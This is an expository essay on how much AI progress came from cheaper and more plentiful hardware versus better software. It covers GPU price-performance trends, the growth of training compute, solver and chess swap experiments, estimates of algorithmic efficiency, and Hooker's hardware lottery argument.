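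Neural networks can also work with less precise arithmetic. Scientific programs often store each number in 64 bits and games in 32, but 16 are enough for much of AI. A 16-bit calculation is faster than a 32-bit one, takes up less of the chip and uses half the memory. Nvidia built 16-bit arithmetic into its data-centre GPUs in 2016. A year later it added Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices and add the results. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Google designed a whole chip on the same principle, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and has let outside customers use it since 2018.

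AI escaped the worst of the slowdown because it could use specialized chips. Doug Burger, an engineer at Microsoft, told MIT Technology Review in 2017 that the performance of general software had begun to level off while AI software was still improving quickly. This was partly luck of the kind Hooker describes in *The Hardware Lottery*, since gamers had paid for the development of parallel chips long before AI researchers had the money to do so.

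### How fast did calculation get cheaper?

The forecasters cared most about price. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* estimates that the price of calculation has fallen in the long run by a factor of ten about every four years, based on data that cover 54 years and 14 factors of ten. Some entries are poorly documented, but an entry can be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the long-run trend. The same error would distort a five-year trend, and Grace (2017) points out that data this noisy could completely hide a threefold improvement.

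When AI Impacts looked only at recent years, it found a much slower fall in price. It used theoretical peak speeds for GPUs from Wikipedia and GPU results from PassMark, a benchmark website. Both sources suggested that the price of 32-bit calculation was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. The pace had been steady since 2011, so any slowdown came before then, though part of the apparent slowdown may come from comparing GPUs with the different machines and measures in the older data.

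Hardware fell well behind Kurzweil's schedule. The cheapest GPU that AI Impacts found in 2017 cost about 3 cents per billion FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) reports that a new search found no GPU with a lower release price per FLOP/s, even after the researchers offered a $20 bounty on Facebook for one. At 3 cents, $1,000 buys about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Kurzweil had expected it to buy 10¹⁶ by around 2020, about 300 times as much. Moravec's target of 10¹⁴ is only about three times what $1,000 buys, if one of his instructions counts as one FLOP.

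CPUs did worse than GPUs. Coyle and Hampton matched SPEC scores to chip prices and fitted a separate trend to each period. Their rates imply that the cost of a calculation on a CPU was falling tenfold every 5 years between 2000 and 2005, every 11 years between 2005 and 2015, and every 71 years between 2015 and 2022. The last figure overstates the slowdown, because on one of their four tests the cost rose. The other three average about 26 years. Pandemic chip shortages may also have contributed, though the slowdown began before them. For GPUs, the figures are 7 years up to 2015 and 12 years afterwards.

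In Coyle and Hampton's data, the rate of improvement halved after 2005, both for CPUs and for the indices that combine CPUs with GPUs. That doesn't quite fit their summary, which dates the slowdown in computing as a whole only to the mid-2010s. GPUs mainly softened this later slowdown. If GPUs did 1% of the world's computing in 2006 and their share grew by 30% a year, the combined cost of computing kept falling tenfold every 12 years after 2015. If their share grew by only 10% a year, the combined cost fell almost as slowly as the cost for CPUs alone. Nobody has good data on the actual share, so how much general computing slowed remains uncertain.

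Epoch AI estimated faster improvement in GPUs than AI Impacts did. It combined two datasets covering 470 GPU models from 2006 to 2021 and found that the 32-bit FLOP/s a dollar buys had doubled every 2.46 years, or grown tenfold in about 8 years. For 26 GPU models that AI researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch AI thought this shorter time reflected researchers' move from middling cards to the best available, not faster technical progress, and settled on an overall doubling time of about 2.5 years.

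Price-performance that grows tenfold every 8 years rises about 17-fold in a decade, compared with only 4-fold at AI Impacts' 2020 estimate of tenfold every 17 years. The table compares the main estimates, with Del Sozzo and colleagues' annual rates converted to the same unit.

| What the money buys | Source | Period | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic, cheapest GPUs at shop prices | AI Impacts | 2011–2020 | 17 |
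| 32-bit arithmetic, cheapest GPUs at release prices | AI Impacts | 2007–2020 | 12.5 |
| 32-bit arithmetic, all GPUs | Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 8.2 |
| 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 8.5 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, cheapest GPUs at shop prices | AI Impacts | 2015–2020 | 10 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 6.7 |
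| 16-bit multiply-and-add, cheapest GPUs at shop prices | AI Impacts | 2015–2020 | 4.5 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of chips. AI Impacts tracked the lowest price per calculation available at each date, whereas Epoch AI fitted its trend line to every chip model. When Epoch AI used only the best-value chip from each month, its figure rose to nearly 10 years. The choice of price also matters. Retail prices include markdowns on older models, and using release prices instead reduces AI Impacts' figure from 17 years to 12.5. Demand from cryptocurrency miners raised prices in 2017, but this explains little of the disagreement, because AI Impacts' figure is still 16 years when data after 2016 are excluded.

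The type of arithmetic matters more than either. AI Impacts estimated that the price of the multiply-and-add operations that Tensor Cores perform fell almost four times as fast as that of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It suspected that this was partly catching up, as designers gave more of each chip to the operations AI needs. Designers can't reassign the same area twice, and they can't keep cutting the number of bits for long. Nvidia's chips have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and each halving roughly doubles the speed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has claimed that GPU performance grows 25-fold every five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues reply that his comparison mixes levels of precision, and that the real rate is not much more than half as high.

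Similar choices explain a gap between two estimates of growth in raw speed. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* estimates that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, and counts the gains from Tensor Cores and special number formats separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 62% a year for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They treat Tensor Cores as the successors of the ordinary circuits and use 32-bit speed for chips from before 2016, so each switch to a more specialised circuit counts as growth. The 62% figure is probably closer to what companies training neural networks experienced, but 36% is the better guide to how fast chips can improve once there are no more specialised circuits to switch to.

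### How fast did training runs grow?

The compute that developers used grew far faster than any of these rates. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a fuller version of the same analysis, describes two ways of estimating the computation used in a training run. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the arithmetic directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed, the length of the run, and an assumed utilization of one third. For AlexNet, which was trained on two gaming GPUs for five or six days, counting the arithmetic gives 470 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the GPU method gives about 500 × 10¹⁵. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size hardly matters next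 to a factor of 300,000.

OpenAI later extended the series back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. During that period, researchers used better machines as they became available, without spending much more. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) also found that growth sped up, but placed the change around 2010.

The slow era is a little hard to reconcile with Moravec's big freeze, the decades in which the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS while computers in general became much faster. OpenAI found that slumps in AI funding had little effect on the compute that learning systems used. The two accounts may describe different programs, since OpenAI counted only well-known learning systems and Moravec described ordinary AI research. A slow machine can also do a lot of arithmetic if it runs long enough, and the early data points are accurate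 only to about a factor of ten.

The 3.4-month doubling time did not last. A tally covering 2012 to mid-2021 gives 6.2 months, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 10 months. The earlier estimates for individual models allow a rough check. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the largest run in OpenAI's series, in late 2017, took 300,000 times as much, or about 1.5 × 10²³. Grok 4, in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a 3,300-fold increase in a little under eight years, or a doubling about every eight months. Growth had slowed by more than half but was still almost four times as fast as Epoch AI's trend for GPU price-performance.

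The total stock of hardware has also grown quickly. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, while the performance of AI chips per dollar was improving by only about 30% a year, so the money invested in that compute more than doubled. Single sites have also become far larger than they were in 2012. Epoch AI lists a planned cluster for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi that would draw a gigawatt, enough for several hundred thousand of Nvidia's current chips.

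GPT-5, the one recent exception, needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, but this had little to do with the hardware on sale. Epoch AI attributes it mainly to competition. OpenAI was in a hurry, and it could improve a smaller model faster than it could run the experiments for a bigger one.

### Where the factor of 300,000 came from

The compute in a training run is the product of four things:

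$$\text{training compute} = \text{hardware bought (\$)} \times \frac{\text{FLOP/s}}{\$} \times \text{running time} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Cheaper chips raise only the second factor. An intermediate case shows how little they contributed. Neural Architecture Search was a Google project in which a program looked for good network designs by training 12,800 of them. OpenAI estimates that it used 800 GPUs for 28 days, each with a peak speed of 4.2 trillion FLOP/s. AlexNet had used two GPUs for about 5.5 days, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion. OpenAI assumed the same utilisation for both, so the increase is

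$$\frac{800}{2} \times \frac{28}{5.5} \times \frac{4.2}{1.58} \approx 400 \times 5 \times 2.7 \approx 5{,}400$$

Faster chips supplied a factor of 2.7, longer running a factor of 5, and more chips a factor of 400.

Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.5 years is a reasonable starting point for explaining the whole 300,000-fold rise. At that rate, a dollar of hardware became about 4 times as productive over the roughly five years that OpenAI's series covers, which leaves a factor of about 75,000 to explain. If the largest runs lasted about a month instead of AlexNet's five or six days, longer running time explains another factor of 5. The remaining factor of about 15,000 has to come from buying more hardware.

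Lower precision would shrink this figure somewhat. In AI Impacts' fastest series, for 16-bit multiply-and-add, a dollar bought about 13 times as much after five years, not 4 times. This is generous, because GPUs with Tensor Cores came out only in 2017. Spending on the hardware for the largest run therefore rose between about 4,600-fold, using this series, and 15,000-fold. Everything else together contributed between 20-fold and 65-fold.

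OpenAI's remarks on cost provide a rough check. The company believed that the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars. Dividing $5 million by 15,000 gives about $330, and dividing it by 4,600 gives about $1,100. Two gaming cards like those used to train AlexNet would cost somewhere in that range.

"More chips" and "more spending" are largely the same factor here, but money alone didn't let researchers use more chips. Anyone with a few million dollars could have bought thousands of GPUs in 2012, but probably couldn't have trained one good network on them. OpenAI reports that between 2014 and 2016 researchers typically trained on 10 to 100 GPUs, because splitting the training data among more of them brought diminishing returns. Researchers could use more GPUs once they had faster connections between chips and methods that kept more processors busy,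 such as training on very large batches of examples at once. Some of the apparent growth in hardware was therefore progress in software, which made it worthwhile to buy hardware that manufacturers could already supply.

### Which hardware kept pace?

The speed of AI arithmetic on a single chip kept up best. Del Sozzo and colleagues picked Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU for each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed grew 69% a year. This is slightly below the rate at which Intel's desktop processors sped up in the late 1990s, when Moore's law and Dennard scaling both still held.

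Unlike in the 1990s, buyers paid much more for faster chips and used much more electricity to run them. The release price of the top GPU rose by 23% a year, and its rated power went from 171 watts to 1,100. The speed at which the top GPU can move data in and out of its memory grew by about 30% a year, less than half as fast as its arithmetic speed. A program that moves a lot of data for each calculation therefore leaves much of a new chip idle and speeds up less than the chip's peak speed suggests.

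The progress was also narrow. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, but its speed on Nvidia's top GPUs peaked in 2022 and then declined because the company used the chip space for AI. By 2025, AMD's best GPU was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at this arithmetic. A climate modeler could therefore reasonably say that Nvidia's hardware hasn't improved since 2022, even though it has become better for training language models.

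Growth in price-performance slowed even for AI chips. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, from 2016, with its recent GB300. After inflation, the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys roughly 37 times as much calculation. That is much better than the trend for GPUs in general, but at the old pace of a factor of ten every four years, price-performance would have grown nearly 180-fold in nine years. Nvidia's high profit margins account for some of the shortfall, and Epoch AI notes that some chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs, offer more calculation per dollar.

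Hardware stopped getting cheaper at the old rate, which forecasters had expected to continue, yet AI got far more compute than that rate implied. Moravec had expected AI researchers to wait for a $1,000 machine, but from 2012 onwards developers paid for bigger ones instead. This growth depends on budgets, which can rise several thousandfold from the price of two gaming cards but not from billions of dollars.

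## How much of AI's progress came from better software?

Bigger budgets paid for most of the growth in training compute after 2012, but over the same years developers also learned to do more with each unit of compute. The most direct way to compare hardware and software progress is to run new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones, as researchers have done for logic solvers and chess engines. This is much harder for programs that learn from data, so most estimates for those come from records of how much compute each model needed to reach a given score.

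### Swapping programs and machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, set up the SAT solver test mentioned earlier as a contest between two teams. One team was three solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a Pentium III computer from 1999, and the other was three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a server from 2019. Every solver got the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each. The researchers also ran each team's solvers on the machine from their own era, which gives four averages.

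| Average number of problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine solved more problems than old software on the new machine, 94 to 80. The two groups tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one program in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that software mattered at least as much as hardware.

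In the table, new software alone added 41 problems and new hardware alone added 27, but the two together added 138, about twice the sum. This partly depends on the choice of problems, since the count will jump if many of them can be solved only with both improvements. But the newer solvers also seem to need newer machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer and only 77 on the old one, fewer than a solver from 2003 solved on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its programmers had tuned it to modern hardware. Older solvers also varied widely in how much they gained from the new machine. The 2003 solver went from 37 problems to 93, while one from 1996 went from 73 to 76.

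The contest's rules somewhat reduced the advantage of newer hardware. Each solver could use only 512 MB of memory and one processor core, so the new machine's extra cores went unused. The researchers also left out many recent problems because they were too big for the old computer.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, ran a similar test for chess. He took Stockfish 8, then one of the strongest engines without a neural network, and limited how many positions it could examine in a game to imitate slower computers, matching these limits to the speeds of real machines. Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level on about 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100 MHz 486, a common desktop processor of 1994, delivers 70 MIPS. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS in 1997. Hippke finds a smaller reduction in compute relative to the ordinary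 chess programs of the time, at most a factor of 100 to 1,000, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

Hippke did not use a real 486, which would probably have done a little worse. By his figures, Stockfish examines about 47 positions per second for each MIPS on a recent processor, but only about 20 on an old Pentium. He also gave the program a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had. Correcting for these differences might shorten the head start by a few years, but most of it would remain.

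The advantage of the new software also shrank on the slowest machines. Hippke says that no algorithm can do very much with a computer from the 1980s. Chess engines built on neural networks lost even more of their advantage on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero can beat conventional engines on modern hardware, but on a Pentium from the 1990s it needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach the same level.

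The reverse test, running an old engine on new hardware, was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first matched a current Stockfish against Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed only that the gap was large. He then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish and found that the older one needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good home processors became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. Measured in chess ratings, the faster processor closed 30 to 50% of the gap between the versions, which leaves 50 to 70% for software. Hippke tested only very fast games but expected the result to hold for slower ones.

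### What the swap misses when a program has to be trained

These tests measure only the compute it takes to run a program. That is fair for a hand-written solver, but a trained model already contains the results of an enormous calculation. A small language model from 2025, running on a home computer from 2015, would beat every program that people ran on that computer at the time, and the whole difference would register as software progress. But nobody in 2015 could have produced the model on that computer, because training it took a data centre.

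Even Stockfish's 32-fold gain between 2013 and 2021 came partly from compute used to train a small neural network, which Stockfish's developers added in August 2020 to judge positions. Hippke's comparison leaves out that compute.

A fair swap of old and new software would have to include training. Andrej Karpathy did half of this in 2022, as Ho and colleagues recount. He rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, kept it at its original size, and trained it with modern techniques, which cut its errors by 60%. The other half would be to train a model using the methods of 1989, or of 2012, with today's compute. Developers have little reason to try this, because it would cost as much as a modern training run and produce an obsolete model.

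### Fixing the score and counting the compute

The usual alternative is to track algorithmic efficiency through the compute needed for a fixed score. If the requirement falls from *F*₁ to *F*₂ over *t* years, software has improved by a yearly factor of

$$\left(\frac{F_1}{F_2}\right)^{1/t}$$

Early work compared existing records. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covered logic solvers, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that software gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. The data were often noisy, and most progress came in small steps.

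Hernandez and Brown studied image recognition by retraining published models and measuring how much computation each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The amount fell 44-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. But this rate is for one test and one level of accuracy. In translation, they found that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less computation than a 2014 model for the same performance, so efficiency doubled every six months. A later study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model instead and found that efficiency doubled every nine months.

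Ho and colleagues used the statistical approach for language models. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. The score was the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. They started from a known rule that relates loss to a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, and let both count for more each year:

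$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{a t}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{b t}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is the publication date in years. The constants *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* describe how quickly the loss falls as models grow. If *a* is 0.3, a model of fixed size performs as though it were about 35% bigger each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so software multiplies effective compute by *e* to the power *a* + *b* each year. In the best fit, effective compute doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is nearly threefold growth a year.

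The transformer, introduced in 2017, alone gave about the same improvement as using seven times as much compute, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The confidence interval for the sevenfold estimate runs from 3 to 46.

Ho and colleagues had trouble separating software from hardware because newer models nearly always had both better methods and more compute. Their formula also doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. They also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software in any given year. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI also gives a wider interval, based on updated data, of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

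### Why recent estimates differ so widely

Tests wear out as models improve. A test that GPT-2 could attempt is too easy for a model from 2025, and one that challenges the newer model would have given GPT-2 a score of zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It then assumes that capability *C* depends on training compute *F* like this:

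$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The number *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the software. To estimate *k*, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

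$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimated software gain is very sensitive to *k* because of the exponent. The second Llama family gives a *k* of 0.20 and a software gain of about fourfold a year. The third gives a *k* of 0.12 and a gain of about twentyfold a year. The lower *k* means that extra compute helped less, so software accounts for more of the observed progress under the formula. Including the statistical uncertainty in each family, the yearly gain ranges from a factor of 1, which would mean no software progress, to a factor of 50. The researchers distrusted the third family's result but found no strong reason to drop it.

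MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of its Technical Governance Team, uses a simpler method and gets a higher answer. Scher picked a series of scores on a widely used index of model ability. For each score, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them to see how fast the compute needed fell. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by his trust in each line gives about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, his overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

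Much of the difference comes from what Scher set out to measure. *Catch-up* progress is how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after somebody first achieves it. *Frontier* progress is the improvement that better software brings to the most capable models, for a given amount of compute. Catching up can be easier because followers know the ability is possible and can learn from the leader's model. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, an earlier language model, using about 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

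*Rosetta Stone* tried to exclude distilled models from its main estimate. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones. Including them makes sense for estimating how soon a smaller company or a criminal group could afford some ability. But the result is weaker evidence that software can replace hardware, because somebody still had to pay for the larger model that the distilled one learned from.

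Scher's method is also sensitive to the choice of starting model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. DeepSeek's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Extrapolating from these two models would suggest that software improves more than 300-fold a year, but Meta probably just used far more compute than it needed. Epoch AI also gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, software would improve 240-million-fold in a year.

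A critic in the comments on Scher's essay thought a few wasteful models explained most of the result. When Scher reran the analysis without the large Llama model and Grok 3, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, so the critic withdrew the point. The critic's other objections are harder to test. Developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests themselves. Newer models also often reason at length before they answer, which uses more compute per answer in exchange for less in training, and Scher counted only training compute.

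The following table compares the main estimates. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals and others are personal judgements.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Many tests, distilled models left out | 6× | 1–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted lines | Compute needed for fixed abilities | 10× | 2–400× |
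| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | All training, including later refinement | 10× | 2–50× |

The third row shows that the estimate depends on the method as well as the data. When *Rosetta Stone* fitted lines much as Scher did, its estimate rose to 10-fold a year, although it describes this version as less reliable. Scher replied, reasonably, that the paper's preferred version rests on only 12 Llama models. Neither side has much data, and the developers of the most advanced models rarely publish how much compute they used.

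Epoch AI's figure is the most recent, and it tries to include *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. The older estimates mostly leave this stage out. There is too little public data on post-training to calculate a trend, so Epoch AI presents its 10-fold figure as a guess that might change from day to day. It does think that software has improved several-fold a year, because different methods agree on that much. Its one check is a comparison between GPT-3 and the open model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but did much better on a test of general knowledge. That implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

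Estimates that agree in this way can't confirm one another if they measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about threefold a year and argues that they describe different things. Two concern the cost of training. The third concerns the cost of running a model, and the essay attributes most of that improvement to developers distilling their best models into small ones.

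A 10-fold gain each year also seems too high for algorithms alone. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't obviously differ enough to explain that. Epoch AI attributes the gain mostly to the better training data mentioned earlier, along with methods that save more at larger scales. Part of the measured software progress therefore came from having more hardware to use those methods on.

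### Dividing the credit

Effective compute is a product, so it is misleading to compare the growth of its two factors by adding them. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If software improves by a factor *s* each year and physical compute grows by a factor *h*, then

$$\text{software's share} = \frac{\ln s}{\ln s + \ln h}$$

If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, software accounts for about 41% of the combined gain on a log scale (ln 3 / ln 15). Its share is about 53% if software improves sixfold a year, and about 59% at Epoch AI's figure of tenfold. These shares differ much less than the rates do because going from threefold to tenfold adds fewer than two doublings a year.

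Software's share also depends on how fast hardware grew. The eight-month doubling between late 2017 and Grok 4 amounts to 2.8-fold a year, and at that rate, rather than fivefold, software's share rises to 51%, 63% and 69%. So software probably supplied around half of the growth in effective compute. Epoch AI's range of 2- to 50-fold, with physical compute growing fivefold, would give a share of 30 to 71%. Scher's 60-fold would give 72%, but it shouldn't be combined with the fivefold figure, because it measures how fast followers catch up and the fivefold figure describes the leaders.

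Ho and colleagues provide a check over a longer period. Their rate of software progress, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold gain, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 42% of the combined gain. They warn that no two models in their data show a software gain anywhere near that large, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with a huge amount of compute.

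They also divided the credit in a way that gave software less of it. They took pairs of models, such as an early network from 2012 and GPT-3, and calculated how much each improvement reduced the loss, averaged over every order in which the improvements could be added. Algorithms explained 5 to 40% of the gain, and larger scale explained the other 60 to 95%. This calculation measures progress by how well the models predict text, rather than by how much compute they seem to have, so the two results need not match.

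Neither answer means that software would have delivered its share of the progress by itself. In the contest between SAT solvers, better hardware alone and better software alone added a total of 68 solved problems, and the other 70 came only from having both. Any division of the credit has to assign those 70 to hardware, to software, or partly to each, and no experiment can determine which is right. The same is probably true of AI, though the only direct tests so far are small.

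### Did researchers measure only the fast fields?

A more general reason to doubt the estimates is that people like to study algorithmic progress where there has been a lot of it. Few would write a paper to report that algorithms for sorting a list have barely improved in twenty years. The same may be true of file compression, database queries and compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. If researchers choose fields in this way, the published studies will make software look as important as hardware even if it usually isn't.

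Some problems leave software little room to improve. One reader of Hippke's first chess experiment gave the example of adding two binary numbers. The first method a sensible person would think of is already close to the best possible, so better software could never have made up for a slow adding machine.

The best evidence on the objection comes from a 2021 survey by Sherry and Thompson, which Ho and colleagues summarise. It covered more than 100 important families of algorithms, many of which had stagnated while others had improved enormously. On problems of moderate size, with about a million items, between 30 and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware. So the objection is right about software in general, because most kinds of program did not keep up with hardware, although the studies of chess and SAT solvers alone would suggest the opposite.

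Researchers sometimes study fields after they slow down. Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, became more than 1,000 times as fast through better software between 1988 and 1995, according to one study that Ho and colleagues cite. Another study found only a ninefold gain from software between about 2001 and 2020, compared with a 20-fold gain from hardware. The two studies used different test problems, so part of the apparent slowdown may not be real, but the comparison suggests that a field's progress can go from very fast to ordinary within a decade.

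The objection matters less for the AI estimates. Researchers may have chosen image recognition and language because they were exciting fields, but these are also the fields whose progress we are trying to explain. A study of sorting would not change how much compute it takes to match AlexNet. Progress was also fast elsewhere in machine learning. Ho and colleagues cite Dorner, who found that the amount of practice needed by programs that learn by trial and error halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task.

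A different kind of selection does affect the AI estimates. Scher's method always picks the model with the lowest compute, so it also picks models whose compute someone has underestimated. An early version of his analysis gave a rate of 200-fold a year, until he found that a couple of the figures behind it were wrong. The tests also favour newer models. The index he used gives a lot of weight to tasks like using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, so older models may look inefficient at tasks their developers never trained them to do. Both errors push the measured rate up, which is a reason to prefer the lower half of the recent estimates.

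## Does finding better software require more hardware?

Measurements of software progress all come from years when the available hardware was also growing. They show that researchers found better methods, but not that they could have found them on the machines they already had. People who doubt that those machines would have been enough usually cite neural networks first, because their main ideas existed for decades before anyone had the hardware to make them work well.

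### Neural networks before and after GPUs

Most of the ideas behind AlexNet were old by 2012. According to Hooker, backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each weight in a network to reduce its errors, was invented in 1963 and reinvented in 1976 and 1988. In 1982, Fukushima and Miyake described a network that recognises shapes wherever they appear in an image, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues combined this kind of network with backpropagation. Most AI researchers did not accept deep networks, which have many layers, as a promising direction until more than twenty years later.

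Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. According to Moravec, the typical AI program of 1989 ran at 1 MIPS. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, training AlexNet would have taken about 15,000 years at that speed, and about 30 years at the 500 MIPS of 1998. Two gaming GPUs did it in under a week. LeCun's team could train a small network to read digits, but could not find out how well a much larger one would do.

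The kind of machine mattered as well as its speed. Hooker explains that a CPU passes data to and from memory through a narrow channel, which the matrix multiplications in a neural network quickly fill. Engineers built special machines for AI in the 1980s, but designed most of them for programs that reasoned with logical rules. A few neural-network chips followed in the 1990s, but they had no consumer market to pay for the next version, and their makers gave up.

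Researchers were training networks on GPUs by the mid-2000s. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, Coates and colleagues did the same task with a small number of GPUs. A rich company could therefore make up for unsuitable chips by buying enough of them, but few universities could have.

Faster chips were only part of the reason AlexNet succeeded. It also learned from a huge collection of labelled photographs that didn't exist in the 1980s. Karpathy's retraining of the 1989 digit network suggests that some later discoveries would have helped even on the old machines.

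This history supports the payoff reading more clearly than the discovery reading. Researchers invented backpropagation and the main network designs on very slow computers. But they couldn't show that these ideas beat the alternatives, so most of the field worked on something else.

### Sutton's lesson and Hooker's lottery

Richard Sutton drew a general rule from episodes like this in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises his argument: AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their programs, but breakthroughs have more often come from simple methods that can use a lot of compute. If Sutton is right, researchers should judge a method by how much it improves on bigger machines, and they can't fully know that until they have those machines.

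Hooker objected in 2020 that extra scale was producing smaller and smaller gains. Inception V4, an image-recognition network, had almost twice as many parameters as Inception V3 but was only slightly more accurate (80% compared with 78.8%). This objection is weaker now, because language models have since improved a great deal with much larger training runs. A better objection is that researchers can't tell from Sutton's rule which simple method to scale up. The transformer and the design it replaced both learn from data with little built-in knowledge, and both improve with compute, but the transformer improves much faster, and somebody had to invent it before it could be scaled up.

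Hooker's own argument in *The Hardware Lottery* concerns ideas that don't suit the available machines. Her main recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to better track how an object's parts fit together. Barham and Isard reported in 2019 that its operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which suit large matrix multiplications. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years, so companies design chips for methods that already have customers. Hooker expects unusual ideas to become more expensive to try as chips become more specialised.

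It is hard to tell which ideas failed because of unsuitable hardware and which failed on their merits. Capsule networks might have transformed computer vision if different chips had been available, or they might just be worse than the alternatives, and Hooker acknowledges that this kind of counterfactual is hard to test. Her most convincing example is neural networks, which eventually succeeded. Their history shows that unsuitable hardware can delay a good idea for decades, but not that it can keep one from ever succeeding.

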